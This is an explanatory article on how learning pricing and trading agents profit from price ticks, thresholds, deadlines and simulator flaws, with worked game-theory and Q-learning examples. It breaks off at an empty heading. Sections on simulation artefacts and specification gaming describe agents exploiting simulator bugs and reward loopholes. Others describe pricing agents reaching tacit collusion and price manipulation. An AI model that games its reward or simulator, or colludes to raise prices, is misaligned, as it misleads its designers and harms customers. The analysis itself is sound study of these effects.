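# How learning agents exploit price steps, thresholds and batch timing in markets and auctions

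## How market rules create steps, and how software agents learn to trade

Markets and auctions use rules to turn bids, orders and reports into trades and payments. Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. Most mechanisms have steps. For example, a price may move only by whole cents, a tax may begin at a certain turnover, or an order that arrives just after the deadline may wait for the next round. A boundary is a point in price, quantity or time at which a participant's treatment changes abruptly or starts to change at a different rate. Anyone who knows where a boundary lies can sometimes profit by staying on the favorable side of it.

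People have always done this, but software now does a good deal of the pricing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set prices for about a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Some newer programs learn to set prices by trial and error, and others reason in words from a description of the market.

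### Where the steps come from

The tick size, called the bid increment in an auction, is the smallest step by which a quoted price may change. Exchanges quote US shares worth a dollar or more in steps of one cent. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a half-cent tick for some of these shares, but the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) delayed the change until November 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Reg NMS resized*, the finer tick would apply to stocks whose average gap between the best buying and selling quotes is 1.5 cents or less, which is almost 1,800 stocks.

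Many markets fill orders at the same price in order of arrival. If the tick is very small, a latecomer can jump ahead of the first order in the queue by offering a slightly better price, at almost no cost. The SEC had earlier proposed ticks as small as a tenth of a cent, and Katten's *SEC revises tick size, access fees and round lot definition*, another law firm's summary, reports public comments that ticks that small might make jumping ahead too easy.

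Cash rounding creates the same problem in shops. The United States has stopped making pennies, and a November 2026 law lets shops round cash totals to the nearest five cents. CBS News' *Trump signs Common Cents Act into law* (2026) gives the example of a $10.02 bill rounded down to $10.00 and a $10.04 bill rounded up to $10.05. The rounded total jumps by five cents when the bill rises from $10.02 to $10.03.

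Thresholds exempt small cases from the full requirements of a rule. A British business must register for value added tax once its taxable turnover over the last 12 months goes above £90,000, according to the government's guide *Register for VAT*, so one more sale can make registration compulsory.

Deadlines come from the need to gather orders. A stock exchange's closing auction collects buy and sell orders until a set time, then fills them together at a single price. Orders collected and filled together are called a batch. An order that arrives a second after the cut-off does not get the closing price.

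### Competing on price

To see what a trader gains from a step, we need to know roughly how traders behave without it. The standard starting point is Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices at the same time and customers then choose where to buy. In the simplest version, the products are identical, the cheapest firm serves everyone, and firms that tie for the lowest price split the customers equally.

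Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, each kettle costs the shop $10, and 100 customers want one. If both charge $15, each shop sells 50 kettles and earns $250. A shop that drops to $14 sells all 100 and earns $400. That cut is its best response, meaning the choice that earns it the most given what the other shop is doing. The other shop's best response is then to charge $13, and the undercutting continues.

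If the shops can charge any fraction of a cent, they stop cutting prices only at the $10 cost, below which they would lose money on every kettle. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. If the shops must charge whole dollars, both charging $11 is also an equilibrium, because cutting to $10 earns nothing and raising to $12 loses every customer. A price grid can therefore have several equilibria where a continuous range of prices has one.

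Most products are not identical, and a slightly dearer shop keeps some of its customers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, model this with a demand formula that much later work has copied. With two firms, firm 1 sells

q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of the products, and μ measures how different customers find them. The 1 stands for customers who buy neither. Calvano and colleagues set a = 2 and μ = 0.25 and give each firm a cost of 1 per unit.

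The Nash price in this market is about 1.473, and each firm earns about 0.223 per period. A single owner of both firms would charge the monopoly price, about 1.925, and each firm would earn about 0.337. Both firms would prefer the monopoly outcome, but it is not an equilibrium of a single round, because a firm that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 while its rival stays put raises its own profit to about 0.412 and lowers its rival's to about 0.200.

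That argument applies to a single round. If the firms compete repeatedly, the prospect of a later price war can outweigh the immediate gain from undercutting. Bichler and colleagues note that sufficiently patient firms can then sustain a wide range of outcomes, including high prices, as equilibria of the repeated game.

### Two kinds of auction

In a sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins. The winner pays its own bid under a first-price payment rule and the highest losing bid under a second-price rule.

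Suppose Ana values a painting at $10 and Ben values it at $7. In a second-price auction, if both bid their values, Ana wins, pays Ben's $7 bid and is $3 better off. Her bid affects only whether she wins, so she gains nothing by lowering it. At $8 she would still pay $7, and at $6 she would lose the painting. Ben has no reason to bid above his value either. If he bids $11, he wins, pays Ana's $10 bid and is $3 worse off.

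In a first-price auction, a bid of $10 would leave Ana with nothing, so she shades her bid below that amount. Suppose Ben bids $7, bids must be in whole dollars, and a coin toss breaks ties. If Ana also bids $7, she has a half chance of gaining $3, worth $1.50 on average. A bid of $8 gains her $2 for certain, so she bids $8. Ben can then win only by paying more than the painting is worth to him, so the two bids form a Nash equilibrium. If bids can instead be in whole cents, Ana bids $7.01 and keeps $2.99. The finer increment moves 99 cents from the seller to Ana, even though both bidders value the painting the same as before.

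Usually Ana would not know Ben's bid, so she would have to weigh a better chance of winning against a higher payment. If each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and Ben bids half of his, a bid of b (up to $5) wins with probability b/5. Ana's average gain is (10 − b) × b/5, which is largest at b = 5, half her $10 value. Bidding half is also her best response at any other value, and the same is true for Ben, so the equilibrium is for both to bid half their values.

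### Q-learning

All of these calculations used information that a real seller seldom has, such as the demand curve and the rival's costs. But a seller does see its own profit at the price it has just charged. Reinforcement learning methods are designed for this situation: an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Research on pricing has relied heavily on one of these methods, Q-learning, although Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that it is especially widespread among firms that price by algorithm.

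A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in, called a state, and a column for each action it can take. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, the state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last period, and the action is the price to charge now. Each firm chooses from 15 prices, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the agent's total current and future profit if it takes action a in state s and then always chooses the action with the highest estimate.

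Q-learning uses a finite table, so the list of prices must also be finite. Even where a market would accept any price, the agent can choose only from a grid, and the experimenter decides how fine that grid is.

After each period the agent corrects one cell:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, ·)]

Here π is the profit the agent has just earned, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest entry in the row for that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far new experience overrides the old estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much next period's money counts today. Calvano and colleagues focus on α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. With that discount factor, earning a profit of 0.223 every period forever is worth 0.223/0.05, or about 4.5, and earning the monopoly profit of 0.337 is worth about 6.7. Entries in the table should end up roughly in that range.

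This example works through one update, using invented table entries. Both firms charged 1.93 last period, and the agent's entry for answering with 1.66 is 5.00. The agent tries 1.66, the rival stays at 1.93, and the agent earns 0.41. In the row for the new state (1.66 for the agent, 1.93 for the rival), the highest entry is 5.20. The bracketed term is therefore 0.41 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.35, and the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.35 = 5.05, so the agent now values undercutting slightly more than before.

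If the other numbers stay the same but the agent's earlier experience in that new state was poor, perhaps because the rival tends to drop its price there, the highest entry might be only 4.60. The bracket is then 0.41 + 4.37 = 4.78, and the cell falls to about 4.97, so the same sale at the same profit makes undercutting look worse. With a discount factor of zero, only the 0.41 would count.

An agent that always chose the price with the highest entry would never learn about the others, so it has to explore. In Calvano and colleagues' study, the agent picks a price at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest entry. This probability shrinks over time as ε = exp(−βt), where t is the number of periods and β is 4 × 10⁻⁶ in their main example. Every choice is random at the start, about two in three are random after 100,000 periods, and fewer than one in fifty are after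 a million.

Learning this way is slow because each period corrects only one cell out of thousands. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the agents took 850,000 periods on average to settle, meaning that neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. The agents are also not guaranteed to settle. Q-learning is proven to converge for a single agent in a stable environment, but each of these agents is part of the other's environment and keeps changing it.

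The table does not mark boundaries. If a price falls on the favourable side of a rounding rule, it earns higher profits, so its entry in the table rises and the agent returns to it. An agent with no representation of the rule can therefore show boundary exploitation, which is behaviour that profits from where a boundary lies and shifts when the boundary moves.

### Networks and language models

With 100 possible prices instead of 15, the two-firm table grows to a million cells. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a large adjustable formula that takes in the state as numbers and outputs estimated values. Adjusting the network after one experience also changes its estimates for similar states, so the agent doesn't have to visit every state. Some versions train a network to output the action itself, which can be any number in a range, so the experimenter no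 longer needs a price grid. The market's own tick still applies, so an order at $10.0137 has to be converted to a price that the exchange accepts. Calvano and colleagues used a table partly because more sophisticated programs involve many modelling choices that look arbitrary to an economist.

In a language-model agent, a large language model already trained on a large amount of text reads about the market and chooses the action. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, uses a design from earlier work by Fish and colleagues. In each period the model receives a goal (maximise long-run profit), its unit cost, a price ceiling, the market's history over the last 100 periods, and the plans and insights it wrote down in the previous period. It writes out some reasoning, updates its notes and sets a price. It has no memory between periods other than these notes. The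 model isn't trained on this particular market, and a whole run lasts 300 periods, during which a Q-learning agent would still be choosing almost entirely at random.

An agent built on a language model can also read the rules before it acts. Given the text of the cash-rounding law, it could work out before its first sale that totals ending in three or four cents bring the shop a little extra. A Q-learning agent has to reach the favourable side of a boundary by chance many times before its table reflects the gain.

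### The collusion index

Researchers need a common scale for how high the agents' prices end up. The collusion index measures how much of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price the average price covers:

collusion index = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

The index is 0 at the Nash price of 1.473 and 1 at the monopoly price of 1.925. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed. The average price settled at 1.775, which gives an index of (1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.302 / 0.452, or about 0.67.

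Some papers use profits instead of prices in this formula, and the results can differ considerably. If both firms charge 1.775, each earns about 0.322, and the profit version gives (0.322 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or roughly 0.87. Profit hardly changes with price near the monopoly level, so firms gain most of the extra profit well before their prices reach it. The average of 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues report is based on profits and describes much the same outcome as the price-based 0.67.

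The benchmarks also depend on the demand model, as *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so each market needs its own. The Nash price may fall between two prices on the grid. On the 15-price grid, two firms that both charged the next grid price above it would score about 0.12 on the profit version without any sophisticated strategy.

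With those cautions, the index is useful for comparing settings. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026), which uses the profit version, found that the average index for Q-learning agents rose from 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.1 to 0.65 at 0.95. The theory of repeated games predicts a rise, since only an agent that gives weight to later periods has a reason to forgo the gain from undercutting now. Calvano and colleagues saw the same broad pattern. Their index fell from over 0.80 to 0.16 as the discount factor dropped to 0.35 but, oddly, rose slightly as the factor dropped further. They suspect that a lower discount factor also changes how fast the agents effectively learn.

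A supracompetitive price is any price above the one-shot Nash price, whatever its cause. In tacit collusion, rivals jointly sustain such prices without communicating. Calvano and colleagues count this as collusion only if a scheme of reward and punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. Bichler and colleagues use the term algorithmic collusion more loosely, for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms reach without being programmed to.

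## What counts as exploiting a boundary

Suppose many of a shop's cash totals come to $10.03, which the US rounding law raises to $10.05. The receipts would look the same whether the shop's pricing software had learned to use the rounding rule or would have picked $10.03 under any rule because it is a good price for what the shop sells.

Behaviour counts as boundary exploitation here if it meets three conditions:

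1. The payoff jumps or bends at the boundary.
2. The behaviour moves when the boundary moves, while costs and values stay the same.
3. The gain comes from where the boundary lies, and not from serving a trade better.

Rounding creates a jump, but at a bend only the rate changes. If a marketplace charged sellers 1% on their first $1,000 of sales and 3% on everything after that, the total fee wouldn't jump at $1,000, but a seller would keep 97 cents of each additional dollar instead of 99.

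An experimenter can test whether behaviour follows the boundary by moving it. Suppose the law rounded to the nearest ten cents, with fives going up. A $10.03 total would round down to $10.00, and the most profitable ending would be a five. If the experimenter retrains the software under that rule, with the same goods and customers, and its totals drift towards endings in five, the rounding rule was driving the prices. This is possible in a simulation, but in a real market one has to wait for someone to change a rule, and costs and demand rarely stay constant in the meantime.

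The condition about serving a trade excludes cases like a fund that has promised its investors the closing price and so must order before the closing auction's cut-off. The fund's payoff jumps at the cut-off, and it would order earlier if the exchange moved the cut-off earlier. But it gains by getting the trade it wants, and almost any other deadline would suit it as well. In contrast, a trader who waits until the last second so that nobody has time to respond gains from the deadline itself.

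Exploiting a boundary may or may not do harm. Rounding a bill up by two cents moves money from the customer to the shop but wastes nothing. A business that closes for December to stay under the VAT threshold may come out ahead, but its customers go without that month. Some thresholds are also designed to keep people on one side of them.

### Where the step sits

The steps discussed so far are all part of the mechanism. In an experiment, the simulator or the learning agent can also have steps, and the three kinds are easy to confuse.

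Wright (2016), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, has all three kinds of boundary in one set-up. Wright put a learning agent into a simulated stock market to check whether strategies from an earlier study formed an equilibrium. The market's rules require whole-number prices. The simulator runs for 1,000 or 4,000 time steps and rounds each trader's randomly drawn arrival time to a whole step. The learner can only demand one of five amounts of profit (30, 60, 120, 240 or 360 in two of the three markets) or sit out. It also distinguishes only 324 situations, formed by combining nine ranges for the profit from buying now, nine for the profit from selling now and four for the time left.

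When an agent trained in a simulator goes live, the exchange's own software replaces the simulator. If the exchange also requires whole-number prices, a profit that came from the price step can remain. No real exchange rounds arrival times to the simulator's clock, so a profit from that rounding disappears. The agent keeps its list of actions, but the list only limits what it can do. The market doesn't treat a demand of 60 as special, so there is no extra profit to be made at that value.

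The simulator's steps are often hard to spot because they look like harmless implementation details. Boukas, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Continuous Intraday Market Bidding*, trained an agent to trade for an electricity storage operator in a German market. Trading there is continuous until it stops at a real boundary, 30 minutes before delivery. The researchers also divided trading time into equal steps and assumed that all other traders act between the agent's decisions, but in the live market a rival can take an order while the agent is still deciding.

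One way to find out whether a profit depends on the time step or the price tick is to shrink the time step and keep the tick fixed. If the profit fades, it depended on the time step. *Reinforcement Learning in High-frequency Market Making* (Zheng and Ding, 2024) gives some theoretical support for this test. It studies market makers, traders who post both buying and selling prices and profit from the gap. Prices in its model sit on a fixed tick grid, while the modeller can make the time between decisions as small as they like. As that time shrinks, the equilibrium between two competing market makers approaches that of a continuous-time market, provided that the continuous-time market has only one equilibrium. With smaller time steps, however, the agent needs more trials to reach a given accuracy. The proof also covers only this model, and a simulator with a coding mistake may not converge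 to anything sensible.

### Profits that exist only in a simulator

A simulation artefact is a profit that exists only because of how someone built the simulator and would disappear in the real market. The best-known cases come from simulated physics, and most involve digital evolution, in which a program scores a population of candidate designs, copies the best with random changes, and repeats the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers.

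Two of these cases involve the simulator's time step. In the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator calculated motion in small steps, using a simple approximation that worked well at ordinary speeds and badly at high ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the accumulated error pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. In later work on soft robots by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator set its time step automatically and used a longer one for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the step so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program corrected this by pushing the cells upward, which added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the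 damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator set its time step.

The third case is about number precision. In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would stop aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared suspiciously quickly. They braked so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero, so the landings were scored as very gentle.

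People remembered these stories because they were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often such things happen. None of them involves a market, either. But they do show that a search guided only by a score can find flaws its builders missed, and a reinforcement-learning agent is also guided by a score.

Market simulators have flaws of their own, usually in how they fill orders. *Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?* (2026) replays recorded orders from stock exchanges. If an agent's order is bigger than everything on display, the simulator prices the remaining shares at the last visible price plus five ticks, however many there are. On Nasdaq data this happened in 2 of 45,444 validation episodes. On data from the exchange IEX, where few shares are on display, it happened for at least one tested policy in 87,073 of 831,443 "wide-book" episodes, or about one in ten.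 An agent that learned to send huge orders into a nearly empty book to get this flat price would be exploiting the simulator's pricing rule rather than a feature of the market.

Recorded data also can't show how other traders would have reacted to the agent's orders. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) rebuilt eight months of trading in ten securities, and the agent's orders had no effect on the recorded market. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the orders were small compared with the total amount traded. That is reasonable as long as they stay small, but an agent that can choose how much to hold has an incentive to hold more if the simulator ignores price impact, the effect of its orders on prices. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026), one strategy's profit kept rising with the largest position allowed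 when the simulator ignored price impact, but flattened or fell beyond a certain size when price impact was included.

### Neighbouring ideas

Most profitable behaviour does not depend on a boundary. In the market studied by Calvano and colleagues, a firm that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 wins customers along a smooth demand curve. No rule changes at 1.66, so the cut is ordinary optimisation.

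A software bug in a live exchange is a closer case. If a rounding error in the exchange's program pays an extra cent at some price, the program is in effect the mechanism, and an agent that seeks out that price meets all three conditions. The remedy differs, because the operator will want to fix a bug but may have good reasons to keep a rule.

A single agent can exploit a boundary, whereas tacit collusion needs rivals whose behaviour jointly keeps prices up. The two kettle shops must price in whole dollars, so both charge $11 and earn a dollar per kettle from the price step, without any threat of a price war.

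Market manipulation is harder to separate, partly because the word has two meanings. Legal definitions usually depend on misleading other traders or creating an artificial price, often with intent. Financial theorists also use it for any round trip, meaning buying and selling that ends with no holdings, whose expected profit comes purely from the trader's own effect on prices. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent in a simulated market that allows such round trips. A purchase of v units raises the price permanently by 0.0001 × v^0.1, and a sale of v units lowers it by the same amount. The exponent is so small that the size of a trade barely affects how far it moves the price. Twenty purchases of one unit raise the price by 0.002, while a single sale of twenty units lowers it by only about 0.000135. A trader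 can therefore profit by buying in pieces and selling all at once, as long as the trades are small enough that a separate trading cost, which grows with the square of their size, doesn't cancel the gain.

The agent was not given these formulas. After 500 practice runs, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything on the last. This was profitable when random price movements were small. At a level of volatility estimated from Microsoft shares, no method tested, including the agent, made a statistically significant profit. The gain isn't boundary exploitation, because it comes from the whole curve of the price response and there is no tick or cut-off to move. If real prices don't respond the way the model assumes, the profit is a simulation artefact.

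*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as meeting the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it. Skalse and colleagues give a more formal definition for reward functions, in which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward (cited in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

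Specification gaming concerns how an agent relates to its designer's objective, while boundary exploitation concerns how it relates to the market's rules. Either can occur without the other. Software that finds the rounding rule for a profit-seeking shop exploits a boundary, but it does what its owner hoped. A trading agent that earns millions from mistakes in how a simulator fills orders games its designer's objective without exploiting a market. Krakovna and colleagues count such simulator bugs as specification gaming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists them separately and suggests checking whether a simple scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour.

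### Four cases

In an auction with a hard close, a bid that arrives a second late doesn't count, so the payoff jumps at the deadline. If the seller moves the close from eight to nine o'clock and a last-second bidder moves their bid with it, their behaviour follows the boundary. Whether they are exploiting the deadline also depends on why they bid late. They are exploiting it if they waited so that rivals could not respond, regardless of how much this earns them, but not if they only found the auction at 7:59. These two cases can't be distinguished by the time of the bid.

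**A seller quoting one tick below a rival.** When one kettle shop charges $15 and prices must be in whole dollars, the other earns $400 by charging $14. With one-cent ticks, it charges $14.99 and earns $499. Undercutting a rival is ordinary competition that benefits customers, and the tick determines only how much they save, here a dollar or a cent. So undercutting is not boundary exploitation, but undercutting by the smallest amount the rules allow comes close. It comes closer on an exchange, where improving the price by a tiny tick also moves the order to the front of the queue.

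**A learner stuck at a high price.** Suppose a Q-learning agent's table starts with low values and the agent stops experimenting before it has tried a price of $12. The entry for $12 stays low, so the agent keeps charging $15. This is a failure to explore rather than exploitation of a boundary, because no market rule changes at either price. Moving the tick slightly would not change the agent's price, but a longer period of random trials might. The high price can still affect real customers, who would pay $15 if the agent went live, although a rival that tried $12 would take the business.

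**A simulator can fill a trading agent's orders at stale prices.** The agent sees shares on offer at $10.00 and sends an order. By the time a real order arrived, the price would be $10.02, but the simulator fills it at $10.00, so the agent gains two cents a share that no real trader gives up. Noble and colleagues found that the most common gap between events in their exchange data was about 29 microseconds, roughly the time an order takes to reach the exchange and show up in its data feed. About a quarter of events followed too quickly to be reactions to the event before. Many were probably rivals racing to act on the same signal. In their test of a fast strategy, the order fails if another event comes first. A simulator that spaces events more evenly leaves out these races and fills too many orders.

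Assumptions about fills and delays can have a large effect on returns. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports an average return of 0.486 with ideal fills, 0.423 with realistic ones and 0.330 with added delays. That is a total drop of about a third, though each average covers only three runs. Any return that depends on impossible fills is a simulation artefact. If a real exchange let fast traders fill old quotes before their owners could withdraw them, the same behaviour could be boundary exploitation.

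### Is it exploitation to use a published rule?

Plenty of traders would object to the word "exploiting". They would say that the exchange chose the tick, published it and applies it to everyone, so an agent that uses it well is trading well, and the exchange can change the rule if it dislikes the result. Appealing to the rule's purpose doesn't help much, because rules are often compromises between people who wanted different things. Even when a single designer sets the goal, Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to separate a clever solution from an undesirable one. They put the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the surprising and decisive move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

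The objection is right about blame, since "exploitation" here carries no accusation. The three conditions do not depend on intent, fairness or the purpose of a rule. They help predict what happens when a boundary moves. If a profit meets them, the behaviour will move with the boundary, and whoever is paying for the profit may stop paying.

Publishing a rule doesn't make exploiting it harmless either. People who write a rounding rule may reasonably expect that few shops will bother to try to gain two cents on a bill. Software can try on every bill, and two cents on each of a million cash bills is $20,000.

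The objection does apply to what counts as serving a trade better. The seller at $14.99 gives customers a lower price, though only by a cent, and people can disagree about whether that cent is a service to customers or what the seller pays to get ahead of other sellers. Moving the tick shows how much of the seller's $499 depends on the tick, but it cannot settle that disagreement.

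## Tick size and the choice among several equilibria

The two kettle shops that must price in whole dollars have an equilibrium at $11, a dollar above cost, and another at $12. If both charge $12, each sells 50 kettles at a $2 margin and earns $100. A shop that cuts to $11 sells all 100 at a $1 margin and also earns $100, so it has no reason to cut. A price of $13 is not an equilibrium, because each shop earns $150 there and could earn $200 by cutting to $12.

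The same reasoning works for any tick size. Suppose both sellers price k ticks above cost, and measure profit in ticks per customer in the market. Each seller earns k/2, because they split the customers. A seller who undercuts by one tick gets every customer and earns k − 1. Keeping the price is at least as good when k/2 ≥ k − 1, which means k ≤ 2. Raising the price loses every customer, and a deeper cut earns less than a one-tick cut. So the sellers are in a Nash equilibrium when both price at cost, both price one tick above it, or both price two ticks above it.

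Two of the three equilibria are fragile because a seller could change its price without earning less. At two ticks above cost, a seller earns the same whether it keeps its price or cuts it by one tick. At cost, it earns nothing and would also earn nothing at any higher price. This fragility arises only because the cost falls exactly on the price grid. If each kettle cost the shops $10.40, they could settle at $11 or at $12, and a shop that moved away from either price alone would earn less.

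Adding a third shop removes the highest-priced equilibrium. Each shop now gets a third of the customers, so keeping its price earns k/3, while cutting by one tick earns k − 1. Keeping the price is at least as profitable only when k ≤ 1.5. At $12 each shop earns about $67 and could earn $100 by cutting, but the equilibria at $10 and $11 survive. With n shops the condition is k ≤ n/(n − 1), which is always more than 1, so one tick above cost remains an equilibrium however many shops there are.

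If the two shops can price in cents, their equilibria are $10.00, $10.01 and $10.02, so it hardly matters which one they reach. With a whole-dollar tick it matters a lot, and the equilibrium conditions alone don't determine which equilibrium the shops reach.

### The same problem on an exchange

Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, study how learning programs choose among such equilibria. In their model, market makers offer one share to an arriving buyer. An offer, a, is how far a market maker's selling price is above the midprice, which is halfway between the best buying and selling prices. It is also what the market maker earns if the buyer accepts. Offers run from 0 to 2 in steps of the tick t. Less efficient market makers stand ready to sell at 2, so nobody can charge more.

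In the kettle market the cheapest seller wins everything. On this exchange the cheapest offer is only more likely to win, for instance because orders take a random time to arrive and the better one may come too late. Dealer i fills the order with probability

Pᵢ = exp(−μaᵢ) / [exp(−μa₁) + … + exp(−μa_I)]

where I is the number of dealers, and its expected profit is aᵢ × Pᵢ. The parameter μ sets how much a better price counts. (In the demand formula of Calvano and colleagues, μ had nearly the opposite role, since a higher value there softened competition.) With μ = 2 and two dealers offering 1 and 2, the cheaper one fills the order 88% of the time. As μ grows without limit, the cheapest offer always wins, as in the kettle market.

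First suppose there is no tick. A dealer that raises its offer slightly earns more per sale but sells less often, and these effects balance when 1/a = μ(1 − P). If all the dealers make the same offer, P is 1/I, which gives the equilibrium

a = I / [μ(I − 1)]

as long as this is below the ceiling of 2. For two dealers and μ = 2, the answer is 1. A third dealer lowers it to 0.75.

With a tick, a dealer can only move by whole steps. If everyone offers a, each earns a/I. A dealer that goes up one tick earns (a + t) × exp(−μt) / [exp(−μt) + I − 1]. Setting this equal to a/I and solving for a gives the lowest offer at which going up doesn't pay, and the same calculation for a one-tick cut gives the highest offer at which cutting doesn't pay:

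L* = tI / [(I − 1)(exp(μt) − 1)]

U* = tI / [(I − 1)(1 − exp(−μt))]

Every offer on the grid from L* to U* is an equilibrium. To find the width of this interval, write x for exp(μt). Then U* is tI/(I − 1) times x/(x − 1), and L* is tI/(I − 1) times 1/(x − 1). The two fractions differ by exactly 1, so

U* − L* = tI / (I − 1)

The interval's width doesn't depend on μ, which only shifts the interval up or down. The interval is two ticks wide for two dealers, one and a half for three, and just over one for a large crowd. Since it is always wider than one tick, it always contains at least one grid offer. An interval two ticks wide contains two grid offers, or three if its ends fall exactly on the grid, as with the kettle shops, where L* is at zero and U* is two ticks above it.

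For two dealers and μ = 2, a tick of 1 makes the interval run from 0.31 to 2.31, so the equilibrium offers are 1 and 2. With a tick of 0.1, it runs from 0.903 to 1.103, so they are 1.0 and 1.1. Both ticks give two equilibria, but the buyer pays 0.1 more in the higher-priced one with the finer tick, rather than 1 more.

### How the starting point selects the equilibrium

With a tick of 1 and μ = 2, each dealer has two sensible offers. Its expected profits are:

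| | Rival offers 1 | Rival offers 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer offers 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Dealer offers 2 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Both dealers would earn the most if both offered 2. But each does best by matching the other, so a dealer that expects its rival to offer 1 should also offer 1. If the rival offers 1 more than about 31% of the time, offering 1 earns more on average. Otherwise, offering 2 does.

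A learning agent starts out mixing the two offers and shifts towards whichever earns more. If both agents start by offering 1 more than 31% of the time, each earns more from 1 and offers it more often, which makes 1 more profitable for the other. If both start below 31%, they drift to 2 in the same way. If one starts above 31% and the other below, they move in opposite directions at first, and the result depends on which of them crosses 31% first.

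An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Cartea and colleagues map the basins by replacing the noisy learning process with differential equations for its average movement, an approximation that becomes accurate as the learning steps become small. The basin of the cheaper equilibrium covers 75.65% of all starting points for Cross learning and EXP3, two methods that adjust the probability of each offer directly, and 77.2% for two modified versions of Q-learning. If every starting point is equally likely, about three runs in four end at the competitive offer of 1, and buyers face an average offer of roughly 1.24.

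That average depends on an assumption about how firms choose their programs' starting values. Cartea and colleagues point out that a firm could choose values that make a profitable equilibrium more likely. But it can't do this alone, because a dealer that starts out almost always offering 2 against a rival that almost always offers 1 will usually end up at 1 itself.

The basins also shift with μ. When μ is about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), only 26.85% of starting points lead to the offer of 1 and the rest lead to 2. When μ is at or below about 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), the offer of 1 is no longer an equilibrium, because a better price wins so little extra business that a dealer facing a rival at 1 does at least as well by offering 2.

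### Three parts of the spread

The distance from the midprice to the best offer is half of the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. Cartea and colleagues divide this half-spread into three parts:

- the equilibrium offer if there were no tick, which reflects how many dealers there are and how strongly a better price attracts orders
- the gap between that offer and the cheapest equilibrium on the grid, which is the mechanical effect of the tick
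- the gap between the cheapest equilibrium on the grid and the one the agents reach, which they attribute to tacit collusion

Applying their formulas to a few cases shows how differently the same price can arise:

| Tick | μ | Offer reached | Equilibrium without a tick | Added by the grid | Added by the choice of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
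| 1 | 1.39 | 2 | 1.44 | −0.44 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 3.69 | 1 | 0.54 | +0.46 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.10 |

In the first two rows, the buyer pays 2 but would pay 1 without a tick. With a tick of 2, the dealers can offer only 0 or 2, and 0 earns nothing, so 2 is their only profitable offer. With a tick of 1, they could have settled at 1 but settled at 2.

A coarse grid can also lower the price buyers pay. When μ is 1.39, dealers would charge 1.44 without a tick, but with the coarse grid 26.85% of runs end at the lower equilibrium price of 1.

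As μ rises, the agents reach the cheaper equilibrium more often, so the part due to selection shrinks. The part due to the grid grows, because the price without a tick keeps falling while the lowest profitable offer stays at 1. In the cases that Cartea and colleagues plot for a tick of 1, the grid part grows by more than the selection part shrinks, so the total excess over the price without a tick rises.

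### What finer ticks do

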